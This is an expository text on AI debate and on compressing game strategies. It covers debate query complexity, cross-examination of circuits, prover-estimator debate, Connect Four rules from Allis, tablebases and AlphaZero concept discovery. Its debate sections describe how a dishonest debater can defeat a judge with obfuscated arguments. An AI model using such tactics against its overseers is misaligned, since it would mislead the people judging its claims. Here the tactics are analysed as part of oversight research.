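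Debate can also check whether a program produced a certain output. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, to always reach the right answer when the honest side plays as well as possible.

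Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in the computation, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that gate. Take the ones column of the nim-sum for heaps of 3, 5 and 7. All three digits are 1, so the correct result is 1, and eight NAND gates compute it. Alice wants the judge to believe that the result is 0:

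| Gate | Inputs | Correct output | Alice's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | digits of heaps 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | digit of heap 3, gate 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | digit of heap 5, gate 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | gates 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | gate 4, digit of heap 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | gate 5, digit of heap 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | gates 6 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

Bob names gate 7. He would lose if he named gate 8, because Alice's value for it follows from her values for gates 6 and 7. The judge reads Alice's values for gate 7 and its two inputs, which are all 1. A NAND gate with two ones must output 0, so Alice's value for gate 7 is wrong. She could have put the error in another gate, but she couldn't have avoided one, because the final output must be correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs and the circuit's inputs are the real ones.

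Bob needs three bits to name one of eight gates, and the judge reads three more, which makes six. In general, a function *f* that a circuit with *s* gates can compute has a debate query complexity of at most

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of 2^40 gates, or about a trillion, the judge reads 43 bits. AlphaZero's search for one move would take about 2 × 10^18 gates, based on the earlier estimate of 4.8 million positions and a billion multiplications per position, with 400 gates per multiplication. In a debate about that search, the judge would still read only about 64 bits.

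Reading so few bits is enough only if the judge knows how the gates connect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everybody knows the circuit, so the judge can look up what kind of gate Bob has named and where its inputs come from. A regular circuit makes this lookup easy, but a person may need help to find one gate among 10^18. Alice still has to write down every value.

The 64 bits are also enough only when the request is for the trace. To settle whether the move wins, Alice and Bob would have to play it out on the board as before. That debate also follows a path through a circuit. A position with White to move is won for White if at least one of the next positions is, and a position with Black to move is won for White only if all of them are. The players start at the top of this circuit and work down, each choosing the branch on their own turns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that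 if the circuit's gates have two inputs, the judge never has to read more bits than the circuit's depth plus one.

A judge can't read much less than this. Each bit the judge reads can influence where they look next, so a judge who reads *q* bits could look in fewer than 2^q places in total. If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so *q* must be at least about log₂ *n*. For an input of a million bits, that is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their statement that around 20 readings would be enough for such an input, however complex the problem. If the circuit has *n*³ gates, for example, the theorem's upper limit is about 63.

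Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when the bits a judge reads from the input are counted along with those from the debate, tossing coins lowers the limit of log₂ *n* by at most about three bits. Randomness seems to help much more when only the debate is counted. Demirci and Say mention an earlier theorem by Condon and colleagues, in which a judge who tosses coins may read the entire input but reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, with a small chance of error.

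### How far debate reaches

Debate can also deal with computations that are far too long to write down. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

The suffix "poly" means that the computer may also use a list of hints. The list depends only on the size of the input, and its length grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. The theorem therefore covers every problem that a computer can solve with moderate memory and such hints, even if solving it takes exponential time. For each of these problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

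One half of the proof starts from a computation that may take, say, 2^100 steps. Alice states what is in the computer's memory halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, there must be an error in the first half or the second half, and Bob says which. Alice then states the memory contents halfway through that part, and so on. After 100 rounds, they reach two consecutive states, and the judge only has to check one step. To spare the judge from reading those two states, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob cross-examines her on it.

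The other half of the proof shows that such short checks can't settle anything harder. A judge who reads *a* · log₂ *n* bits has at most *n^a* places to look at, so the debaters can leave out the rounds the judge would never look at. Later messages may depend on the missing ones, so the honest debater imagines an arbitrary message from the opponent and carries on as if it had been sent. A table of the judge's possible readings and decisions can then serve as the hints.

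Large-board chess with a limit on moves without progress is in PSPACE, so debate can settle every position. Without such a limit, we don't know whether it can, because nobody has shown whether PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. If no position may occur twice, debates of reasonable length provably can't settle every position, since deciding some positions takes exponential memory. Debate requires an opponent, but not the special algebra behind verifiable delay functions.

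Nobody can currently show that debate requires many queries for a particular strategy either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if some problem in NP had a debate query complexity of at least log₂ *n* + 6, its circuits would need at least 8*n* gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n* gates.

### When the honest side can't find the error

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and strong programs can have surprising gaps. If Leela Chess Zero had to argue for the mate in five that its search missed, it might lose the debate even though the claim is true. Using two copies of the same program is particularly risky, since they will probably miss the same things.

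A debater can also know that a claim is false without knowing where the error is. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903.

In an imagined debate in 1890, Alice claims that 2^67 − 1 is prime. If it isn't, it has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is about 12 billion. Alice claims that there is no divisor in the lower half of this range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which, so he has to guess which half to challenge. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 34 guesses they reach a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide 2^67 − 1, and the judge then decides for Alice.

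Alice doesn't need to know where the divisor is either. She only has to divide the claim into so many parts that Bob can't search them all. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by believing Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same thing in a debate about 2^61 − 1, which is prime.

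Chess offers many opportunities for such arguments. Alice might claim that an attack forces mate when one defence out of 1.5 million lines refutes it. If Bob is an experienced player, he may be sure that the attack is unsound and still fail to find the defence. Cross-examining a completed computation doesn't have this problem, because Bob can recompute every gate if he has as much time as Alice had. The problem arises when Alice makes claims about parts that neither of them has worked out.

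### Estimating the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a different role for Bob. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

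Suppose Alice divides the 12 billion numbers into 12,000 blocks of a million, and Bob gives each block a 1 in 12,000 chance of containing a divisor. His estimates are consistent with there being one divisor somewhere, so they imply that Alice's overall claim is probably false. To win, she would have to name a block where his estimate is clearly wrong. She doesn't know where the divisor is, so she now has to guess instead of Bob.

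But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a number that really is prime. Each estimate would be too high by only 1 in 12,000. Alice would be right about every block, but the difference in any one block would be too small to convince anybody.

The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. Roughly, a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. Under this condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. An argument that rules out 12,000 blocks one by one isn't stable, because tiny doubts about each block add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

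A forced mate looks just as fragile, since a single good defence refutes it. If Black has 1.5 million lines, a one-in-a-million doubt about each is enough to undermine the claim. Positions with several independent ways to win seem more promising, because an error in one doesn't matter much. The condition may therefore fail for the narrow, surprising combinations that people most want explained.

### Claims and judges outside the theorems

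The claim also has to have an exact meaning. Anyone who knows the rules can decide at the end of the game whether "White mates within five moves" came true. If the claim is "White's attack is too strong," two debaters could agree on every move and still argue about it, and their last statement might be something only a grandmaster can judge. In the theorems, the debaters know exactly how the judge will evaluate any position or gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, or when the question involves human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few readings as the theory predicts.

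Ordinary language made missing evidence hard to notice in Ought's experiment with film reviews. A 2023 chess experiment on the forum LessWrong was closer to the problem of judging advice about strategy. Weak players faced stronger opponents with advice from several experts, some of whom were secretly trying to make them lose. The players could question the experts and listen to them argue, but had to decide whom to trust. The organisers completed too few games to show how often honest advice wins. The task was also harder than judging a forced mate, because most positions had no short line of play that would prove either side right.

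### One claim at a time

When the conditions hold, the judge of a debate gains a justified belief in one claim, such as that White can force mate or that the program really chose this move, with no more effort than a person can manage. That meets the request for correctness or for a trace. Unlike a person in HCH, the judge doesn't have to think of the sub-questions.

The judge's belief applies only to this position. If Black's king's pawn stood one square further forward, the sacrifice might fail, and the judge would need another debate to find out. The judge has seen nine moves, chosen by an opponent who was trying to avoid mate rather than teach. A strong player might recognise a useful pattern in them, but the theorems don't guarantee one. In the coin-tossed maze, a debate about one junction can't help with the next.

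A debate can help with new positions only if the claim is general. For example, someone could claim that the player to move at Nim wins exactly when the nim-sum is not zero. An opponent could challenge any step of the proof, and a judge who accepted the claim could apply it to every set of heaps. But somebody has to find such a rule before anyone can debate it.

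## How far known strategies have been compressed

People have found short rules for several games besides Nim. We can check a rule against the game's solution if we know it, or at least against a trained program if that is all we have. A strategy can count as compressed because it takes fewer bits than the one it replaces, because it does so without playing worse, or because a person can learn it and use it at the board. A strategy often meets one of these standards but not another.

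### Two rules that never lose

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping men into the columns of an upright board. Each man falls to the lowest empty square, and the first player to line up four men horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The usual board has seven columns, a to g, and six rows. Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, calls the first player White and the second Black. He proves that on a board with six columns and any even number of rows, Black can avoid losing with two rules:

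1. In columns a, b, e and f, play directly on top of the man White has just played.
2. The first time White plays in c or d, play in the other of these two columns. After that, play on top of White's man if the column has room, and otherwise play in the other middle column.

The first rule gives Black every even-numbered square in columns a, b, e and f. The second gives Black at least one of the two middle squares in every odd-numbered row. Each player takes one of c1 and d1. From then on, White's men in the two middle columns land on even squares and Black's land on the odd squares above them, until one of those columns is full.

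White therefore can't line up four men. White never gets more than two in a row vertically. Four men side by side on a six-column board must cover both c and d, so Black blocks every odd row. They must also cover b or e, so Black blocks every even row. A diagonal through a and b, or through e and f, includes an even square in one of those columns, and Black holds those squares. The only other diagonals run from b to e. Their squares in b and e are three rows apart, so one of them is even and Black holds it.

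A child can follow these rules, and the proof takes a few minutes to check. The rules also work on a board a thousand rows high, for which nobody could write out a table. But following them isn't perfect play. If White blunders, Black may have a forced win that a player following the rules can miss. Like Zhou and Riis's champion, this player gets a good result from the starting position without knowing the best move in every other position.

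Allis found the rules with the help of VICTOR, a program he had written to build proofs from nine kinds of strategic rule. It showed that Black could get a draw on six small boards. Its proof for the empty six-by-six board was a list of eleven rule applications. When VICTOR got a similar result with eight rows, Allis looked into why and reduced the list to two rules. He could do this because VICTOR's proofs were in terms a player could read. He would have been unlikely to find the same idea in a log of the positions a brute-force search had visited.

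### A paragraph in place of 23 billion lines

In a simpler rule for the usual seven-column board, which Allis calls follow-up, Black always plays on top of White's last piece. This can be exactly right later in the game, but from the start it loses almost at once, because White can take d1, c1, e1 and b1.

Suppose the first eight men go to c1, d1, d2, d3, d4, d5, d6 and c2, with White playing first. Column d is now full, and every other column has an even number of empty squares. White can't win if Black plays follow-up for the rest of the game, because White then gets only odd squares outside column d and holds only even squares inside it. A horizontal four must include a square in column d, but Black holds that square in odd rows and gets all the other squares in even rows. A diagonal four must cross two neighboring columns other than d, so it needs an even square in one of them, which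 Black gets. A vertical four is impossible because the colors alternate in every column.

White still has 17 moves to make and can choose the order of the columns, which allows

17! / (3!⁵ · 2!) = 22,870,848,000

different lines of play. A proof tree would contain them all. Since many of them lead to the same positions, a table would need only 3,072 entries, one for each position that can arise after a move by Black. The argument in the previous paragraph replaces both, and it also shows why the strategy works.

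It is based on Claimeven, the first of Allis's nine rules. If an even square and the odd square below it are both empty, Black can wait until White plays the lower one and then take the upper one, so White can never complete a line of four through the upper square. Another rule, Baseinverse, applies to two squares that are both playable. If White takes one, Black takes the other, so White can't complete a line that needs both.

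Several applications of these rules can cover a whole position. In one of Allis's examples, White could still complete 20 lines. Black claims a4, a6, b4, b6, e4, e6 and f4 by Claimeven and uses Baseinverse on a1 and b1. Each of the 20 lines contains one of the seven claimed squares or both a1 and b1. The board has only 69 possible lines of four, so a person can cross out the ones Black has already blocked and check the rest. This certificate is short, and a player can understand each step.

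The rule applications must also be compatible. If White plays b1, Baseinverse requires Black to answer at a1, so Black can't also rely on Claimeven to take b2. Together, the applications must cover every line White could complete. If one line remains open, Black may have to spend a move blocking it and lose the other claims.

VICTOR lists every rule application that would block at least one line, often several hundred, and looks for a compatible set that blocks every line. This takes at most about ten seconds. If it finds no such set, the result is inconclusive.

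Follow-up also solves a different game on the same board. *Misere Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2024) considers the version in which a player who connects four loses. The second player can win this version by playing follow-up from the first move. They get only even squares, so they can't complete a diagonal or a column. They also can't be the first to complete four in a row, because the opponent would already have completed four in the row below and lost. The opponent must eventually connect four, because they would get the whole bottom row if the game continued. This strategy fits in one sentence, and nobody has found anything close to that for standard Connect Four, even though the two games have the same legal moves until somebody connects four.

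### Rules of thumb and rules with proofs

A Connect Four player who wants to judge a new position can often do so by looking at threats, meaning empty squares that would complete a line of four. Players can't pass, so late in the game somebody has to play the square below a threat. Allis works out who benefits when each player has one threat, the threats are in different columns, and no others arise:

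| White's threat | Black's threat | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Odd row | Even row | White wins |
| Even row | Even row | Black wins |
| Even row | Odd row | Draw |
| Odd row | Odd row | Draw |

For example, suppose White needs b3 and Black needs e2. Column b has one man, on b1, column e is empty, and the other columns are full. Eleven squares remain, so it is Black's turn. Black can't play b2 without letting White take b3, so Black plays e1 and White blocks at e2. They fill the rest of column e, with White taking e6, and Black has to play b2.

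This table gives a player something closer to understanding than a list of moves does, because the player can apply it twenty moves before the end. But it has exceptions. In Allis's own example of two odd threats, Black wins by making a new threat while the players are filling a column.

Plausible rules can also be wrong. Allis quotes four for tic-tac-toe: win if you can, block if the opponent could win next, otherwise take the center, and otherwise prefer corners to edges. You can beat someone who follows them by taking a corner and then the opposite corner. Your opponent answers in the center and then in a third corner. You then take the last corner and threaten two lines at once. The rules choose sensible moves in most positions, but success against casual players wouldn't prove that they are safe. Allis therefore accepted a rule into VICTOR only with a proof of what it guarantees.

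The nine rules weren't enough for the standard board. White can win there, but only by starting in the middle column. VICTOR found rules that give Black at least a draw after any other first move, on every seven-column board with an even number of rows. For the middle opening, Allis had to combine the rules with search. Analyzing Black's four possible replies took about 350 hours of computing time and produced a database of roughly half a million positions. With the database and the nine rules, VICTOR always wins as White and needs a few seconds per move.

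Before this result, two experts had thought that Black could at least draw. In one of the four variations, where Black answers at c1, Allis himself thought White should continue at c2, but a long search showed that this allows a draw, while VICTOR's suggestion, f1, wins. In many won positions White has only one winning move, and according to Allis the hardest positions depended on short tactical sequences that his rules didn't capture.

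Half a million positions are a tiny fraction of the 7.1 × 10^13 that Allis gives as an upper limit for the whole game. James Allen, who solved the game independently at about the same time, used a brute-force program that examined about six billion positions. Measured in bits, Allis's compression is enormous, and White loses no strength. But a person who read one position every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost six months to get through the database once, and wouldn't remember it afterwards.

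### From 90 gigabytes to 12 kilobytes

Allis ruled out a table of every position because building one would have taken at least four terabytes of storage. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a program that built one in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. The finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes, about one bit for every hundred positions in Allis's count, although that count includes many positions that can't arise in play.

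The program stores the positions as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a white man on d1. If two paths through a diagram lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram contains those questions only once. This saves a lot of space when many different positions lead to the same remaining questions, but a person learns no more from reading the diagram than from reading an ordinary table.

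A strategy needs much less storage if a program may search during the game. In the Hacker News discussion *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, John Tromp describes a 12-kilobyte table of results for the roughly 68,000 positions that can arise after eight moves. From there, a program can solve any later position within seconds. By Levin's measure, a search of ten billion steps adds only about 33 bits to the table's 96,000. Tromp's program plays perfectly in every position, but a person who memorized all 96,000 bits would still need a computer to do the search.

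WeakC4, a recent project, is also designed to avoid search. It gives winning moves only for the first player and leaves out positions that this player would never allow. According to daily.dev's *WeakC4, or Distilling an Emergent Object*, the solution starts with a small tree of opening moves. Each branch ends in a position with a single annotated diagram that describes perfect play to the end of the game. The annotations build on Claimeven and rank the possible replies by priority. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* gives the total size as about 150 kilobytes, but the article is an AI-generated summary, so the figure needs confirmation.

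WeakC4 comes with a deck of flash cards for learning the openings, which makes it the most serious attempt to give people a winning strategy for the standard game. Nobody seems to have tested how well people learn it. One commenter on Hacker News complained that the solution offers little a person could memorise apart from the flash cards and one simple approach based on even squares.

Tromp considers WeakC4 a generalisation of Allis's rules rather than a new kind of solution. He attributes its small size partly to its author's choice of winning moves that keep the tree small. When a position has several winning moves, some lead more quickly to positions that a diagram can cover. *Semi-Strongly solved* chooses among such moves by a fixed rule, preferring the one closest to the center and, if two are equally close, the one further left.

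Most ways of choosing among equally good moves give an incompressible strategy, as with the coin-tossed tie-breaks in chess. But we only need one strategy with a short description, and a program that learned by playing against itself was not trained to find it. So even if we can't shorten a program's own strategy, we may still find a much shorter one that is just as strong.

### Chess endgames

Chess players can use a tablebase to look up the exact result of any position with few pieces left. Programs build tablebases by working backwards from the final positions, as Schaeffer's team did for checkers.

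Simple symmetries shrink these tables. A king and two bishops against a king and a knight have at most 2 · 64⁵ arrangements, or about 2.1 billion, counting which side is to move. Because there are no pawns, the board's eight rotations and reflections don't affect the result, and neither does swapping the two bishops. A table therefore needs at most about 134 million entries, a sixteenth as many. The smaller table keeps all the information, but no person could learn that many entries.

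The endgame specialist John Roycroft tried to master this ending in the 1980s. He could look up the best moves for any position in a complete database, but he fell short of full mastery. In larger endgames, forced wins can run to hundreds of moves, and strong players often can't explain what most of the moves are for when they replay them. The database proves that each move is correct, and a program can check the proof, but neither helps players much with the next position.

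Alen Shapiro and Donald Michie wanted rules a person could read for the ending of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion. A program can derive a decision tree, a branching series of questions, from examples in a database, but a single tree for the whole ending can classify positions accurately and still make no sense to a chess player. In their method, structured induction, a human expert first divides the main question into smaller ones that players would recognise, and the program then derives a small tree for each. The resulting rules are readable, but they cover only one small ending and depend on someone already knowing how to divide the question.

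Chess players' own rules for endgames are much shorter, but they apply only under certain conditions. For example, when a pawn runs to promotion on its own, we can draw a square with one side reaching from the pawn to the last rank. The defending king catches the pawn exactly when the king can step into this square, provided that no pieces get in the way and the pawn can't make a double first step.

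Richard Réti composed a famous exception to the rule in 1921. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White's king is two moves too late to catch Black's pawn, and Black's king can easily stop White's. But White draws by moving the king diagonally to g7 and f6, which brings it closer to both pawns with each step. If Black keeps advancing the h-pawn, White's king helps its own pawn promote, and if Black takes time to stop that pawn, White's king catches the h-pawn. The rule is correct for a single pawn, but a player who relied on it in this two-pawn position would wrongly conclude that White loses.

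### Smaller copies of trained networks

Researchers usually compare a compressed version of a strong learned program with the original by average score, because nobody knows the right move in most positions the program faces. In distillation, they train a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In pruning, they delete connections that seem to contribute little and often retrain the rest. Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2015 that much smaller networks could play Atari games about as well as the networks they imitated.

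Some tasks don't need a large network. In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear controllers for simulated walking robots. A linear controller computes each motor command by multiplying every sensor reading by a fixed number and adding up the results. These controllers scored about as well as the neural networks that other researchers had used for the same tasks. A person can check a single command with a pocket calculator, but can't tell from the fixed numbers why the robot stays upright.

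Decision trees are easier to read. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, extracts them from trained networks as follows:

1. Grow a tree that imitates the network's choices in a set of recorded situations.
2. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in every situation the tree gets into.
3. Add these situations to the set, giving more weight to those in which a wrong choice is costly, and grow a new tree.

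The second step is necessary because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached in its own games, so those games contain no examples of how to recover. In the video game Pong, a tree extracted this way could match the network's score when given the positions of the ball and the paddles as input. A program can also prove that a statement about a tree holds for every input, such as that the tree will never miss the ball in a simplified version of the game.

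Chess engines offer a different kind of compression. In 2024, a DeepMind team trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The network chose its moves without searching. It played at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games, but was weaker than Stockfish. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't reliably avoid a draw by repetition. In completely won positions, it rated many moves as equally good and sometimes moved back and forth without making progress.

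This network saves time at each move but takes up more storage than Stockfish itself, and it is no easier for people to read than Stockfish's search. Still, it shows that a fixed amount of computation can replace much of a deep search with only a moderate loss of strength. Its aimless moves in won positions would hardly show up in a count of moves that spoil the result, because each one, taken alone, keeps the win.

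### When no short rule turns up

Suppose a researcher applies tree extraction to a perfect player of Nim with seven heaps of up to 15 objects each. Each heap size has four binary digits, so a position has 28. The tree can test only one digit at a time and must determine whether the player to move can win.

In a lost position, every column contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit makes one column odd, which makes the position a winning one. A branch of the tree can therefore end in "lost" only after checking all 28 digits, and it covers only one position. The first six heaps can have any size, and they determine the seventh, so there are 16⁶ = 16,777,216 lost positions and the tree needs at least that many branches. A researcher who didn't know about the nim-sum might well conclude that the strategy can't be compressed.

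A binary decision diagram needs only 52 questions because its branches can share later questions, which a tree has to repeat on every branch. The diagram goes through the seven digits of one column, keeping track of whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This takes one question for the first digit and two for each of the other six, or 13 per column. If the count ends up odd, the position is won. If it is even, the diagram goes on to the next of the four columns.

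Zhou and Riis's networks had trouble with the same property and did little better than chance with seven heaps. An attempt at compression may therefore fail simply because the researcher used the wrong kind of description or the wrong learning method. Even an exhaustive search over small trees would rule out only small trees. By Chaitin's theorem, we can't prove in general that no short description exists.

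A successful test can also mislead. Suppose a short rule chooses the same move as the original program in all 10,000 positions sampled from ordinary games. We can then be 95 percent confident that the two disagree in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 positions of this kind. In a game with 40 decisions, that still allows a disagreement in roughly one game out of 80. The estimate holds only for games like those in the sample. An opponent who finds a position where the rule fails can steer towards it every time, as in the tic-tac-toe example.

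Allis's rules for the six-column board don't have this weakness, because the proof covers every possible game. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the rule achieves, which we have for solved games and small endgames but not for most positions in chess or Go. In those positions, a short rule that seems to match a strong program can summarize its usual play well, but we should expect exceptions where the play is most surprising.

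A smaller size does not make a strategy easier to use. Tromp's table is shorter than the text of Allis's thesis, but of the two, only the thesis helps a person understand Connect Four. Every strategy in the table below that a person can use in full relies on a simple, proven pattern.

| Strategy | Size | Playing strength | Can a person use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim-sum rule | One line | Perfect | Yes |
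| Follow-up in reversed Connect Four | One sentence | Proven win for the second player | Yes |
| Allis's rules for six columns | Two rules | Proven draw or better for Black | Yes |
| VICTOR on the standard board | Nine rules and about 500,000 positions | Proven win for White | The rules, but not the database |
| WeakC4 | About 150 kilobytes, unconfirmed | Win for the first player | Partly, with flash cards |
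| Tromp's table with search | 12 kilobytes plus a search program | Perfect | No |
| Connect Four table of 2025 | 89.6 gigabytes | Perfect | No |
| Two bishops against a knight | At most 134 million entries | Perfect | Roycroft fell short of mastery |
| VIPER's tree for Pong | A decision tree | Matches the network's score | It can be read, but is hard to memorise |
| Linear walking controllers | A short list of numbers | About the same average score | Only to check single commands |
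| Chess transformer without search | Larger than Stockfish | Grandmaster level in fast games, below Stockfish | No |

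## What has been explained of superhuman play

Even without a full strategy that people can learn, players and researchers have answered smaller questions about superhuman chess and Go, such as why a particular move is good or which board features a network has learned to detect.

### Lines of play and the judgment behind them

AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a search with neural networks. Only the search is easy to show, because anyone who knows the rules can follow a line of play on a board. A network's score for a position is more like a strong player's feeling that the position is good. The score depends on a huge number of training games, and nobody can trace it back to particular ones.

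A programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to support each score with a few lines of play in which the favored side does well. But the program would have selected these lines because they fit the score, so they would reveal little about what produced it, even if they persuaded a viewer and the score was right.

A human grandmaster may also choose a move by feel and think of an argument for it afterwards. If somebody refutes the argument and the grandmaster still prefers the move, the choice didn't depend on the argument. A grandmaster who played only the moves that are easiest to justify in words would probably play worse.

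One reply is that a player can test other moves against the program. Chess players who don't understand the solution to a puzzle often enter their own move into an engine to see what goes wrong. If the engine responds with a bishop move that blocks the attack, the player learns something that no preselected line would have shown. Because the player chooses the alternatives, the program can't show only the lines that support its score.

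But each question may take a whole game to answer, and the answer often raises another question. The program also only shows that one alternative after another fails, without giving a general reason, so the player has to work out what the failures have in common. This is harder in Go than in chess, because one Go move can be better than another by two points that only become visible a hundred moves later.

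A full search and a network are both far too big to read, but a search can be cut down to a few branches that each still make sense to a player. A page of the network's multiplications would make no sense to them. Kowalski and colleagues' proposals for a more explainable search use no knowledge of the particular game, so they could help explain the search in any game but not what the network's scores mean.

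How much a player learns from a line also depends on the player. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, quotes an observation from *The Game Is Not over Yet* that a program's main line helps most when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, the program chooses a move by evaluating the whole board, and that evaluation is difficult to explain in human terms.

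Park also considers whether later programs became harder to explain because of how DeepMind built them. AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and its successors combined the two. Park compares suggesting moves to forming hypotheses, and evaluating positions to choosing the best hypothesis. If the separation made AlphaGo's decisions easier to follow, combining the networks removed that advantage. But a combined network still outputs a probability for each move and a score for the position, so we can tell a suggestion from an evaluation. Neither design shows why the numbers are what they are, and Park acknowledges that nobody has proved AlphaGo is more explainable than its successors.

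### Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone diagonally above one of Lee Sedol's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move one line lower. The professional commentating placed the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off because he thought he had misread the move. Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply.

AlphaGo's move-suggesting network, trained on human games, estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move. AlphaGo's search and evaluations therefore had to outweigh that low estimate. A recent KataGo network, trained on self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. The same move can thus come from a deep search in one program and from the network's initial suggestion in another, so we cannot learn how a particular program found the move from an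 explanation of why it is good.

By KataGo's evaluation, the move was very good, but other moves were about equally strong. The move barely changed the winning chances, and Lee's reply was fine. The sequences that could follow aren't especially complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting stones will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, and no short line of play can prove that they will. Professionals who now find such moves natural have mostly adjusted their intuition by practicing with programs, rather than by learning a rule they could state.

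### Looking for concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people hadn't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights for the numbers inside one layer of the network. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each number by its weight and add up the results.

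They looked for concepts that lie behind a plan, so they compared two lines from AlphaZero's search: the one it preferred and a clearly worse one. If the concept motivated the plan, it should be more strongly present in the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred and the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small makes most of the weights zero. Some further condition has to exclude the vector of all zeros, which would otherwise always be the solution.

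Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 9, 4) in the preferred line and (3, 5, 4) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 9 for the preferred line and 5 for the worse one, so the second number alone can represent the concept. The real layers have up to 16,384 numbers, and one pair of lines leaves many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off at later moves. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

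The method produces many vectors that are useless or already familiar to players. To find unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates these versions probably appeared late in training. They then filtered the vectors in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions that fit the vector and took an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They kept a concept only if the student agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves in these positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random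 positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept's positions improved the student more than training on random ones, and 50 passes through the concept's small set improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

To test whether each concept was new, the researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded the numbers in each layer. In layer 19, the records varied in 7,857 independent directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. A concept passed if the main directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number from human games, however many directions were compared. This test removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts survived both filters.

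This measures how people play, not what they know. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely use it, because opponents avoid it or it is risky when time is short. Such an idea would look novel by this measure. The comparison also uses AlphaZero's own layers, so it can't detect a human idea that AlphaZero never learned to represent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. Players first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and did not tell the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's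 move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth improvement as 6 percent, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of about 9 percentage points. Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

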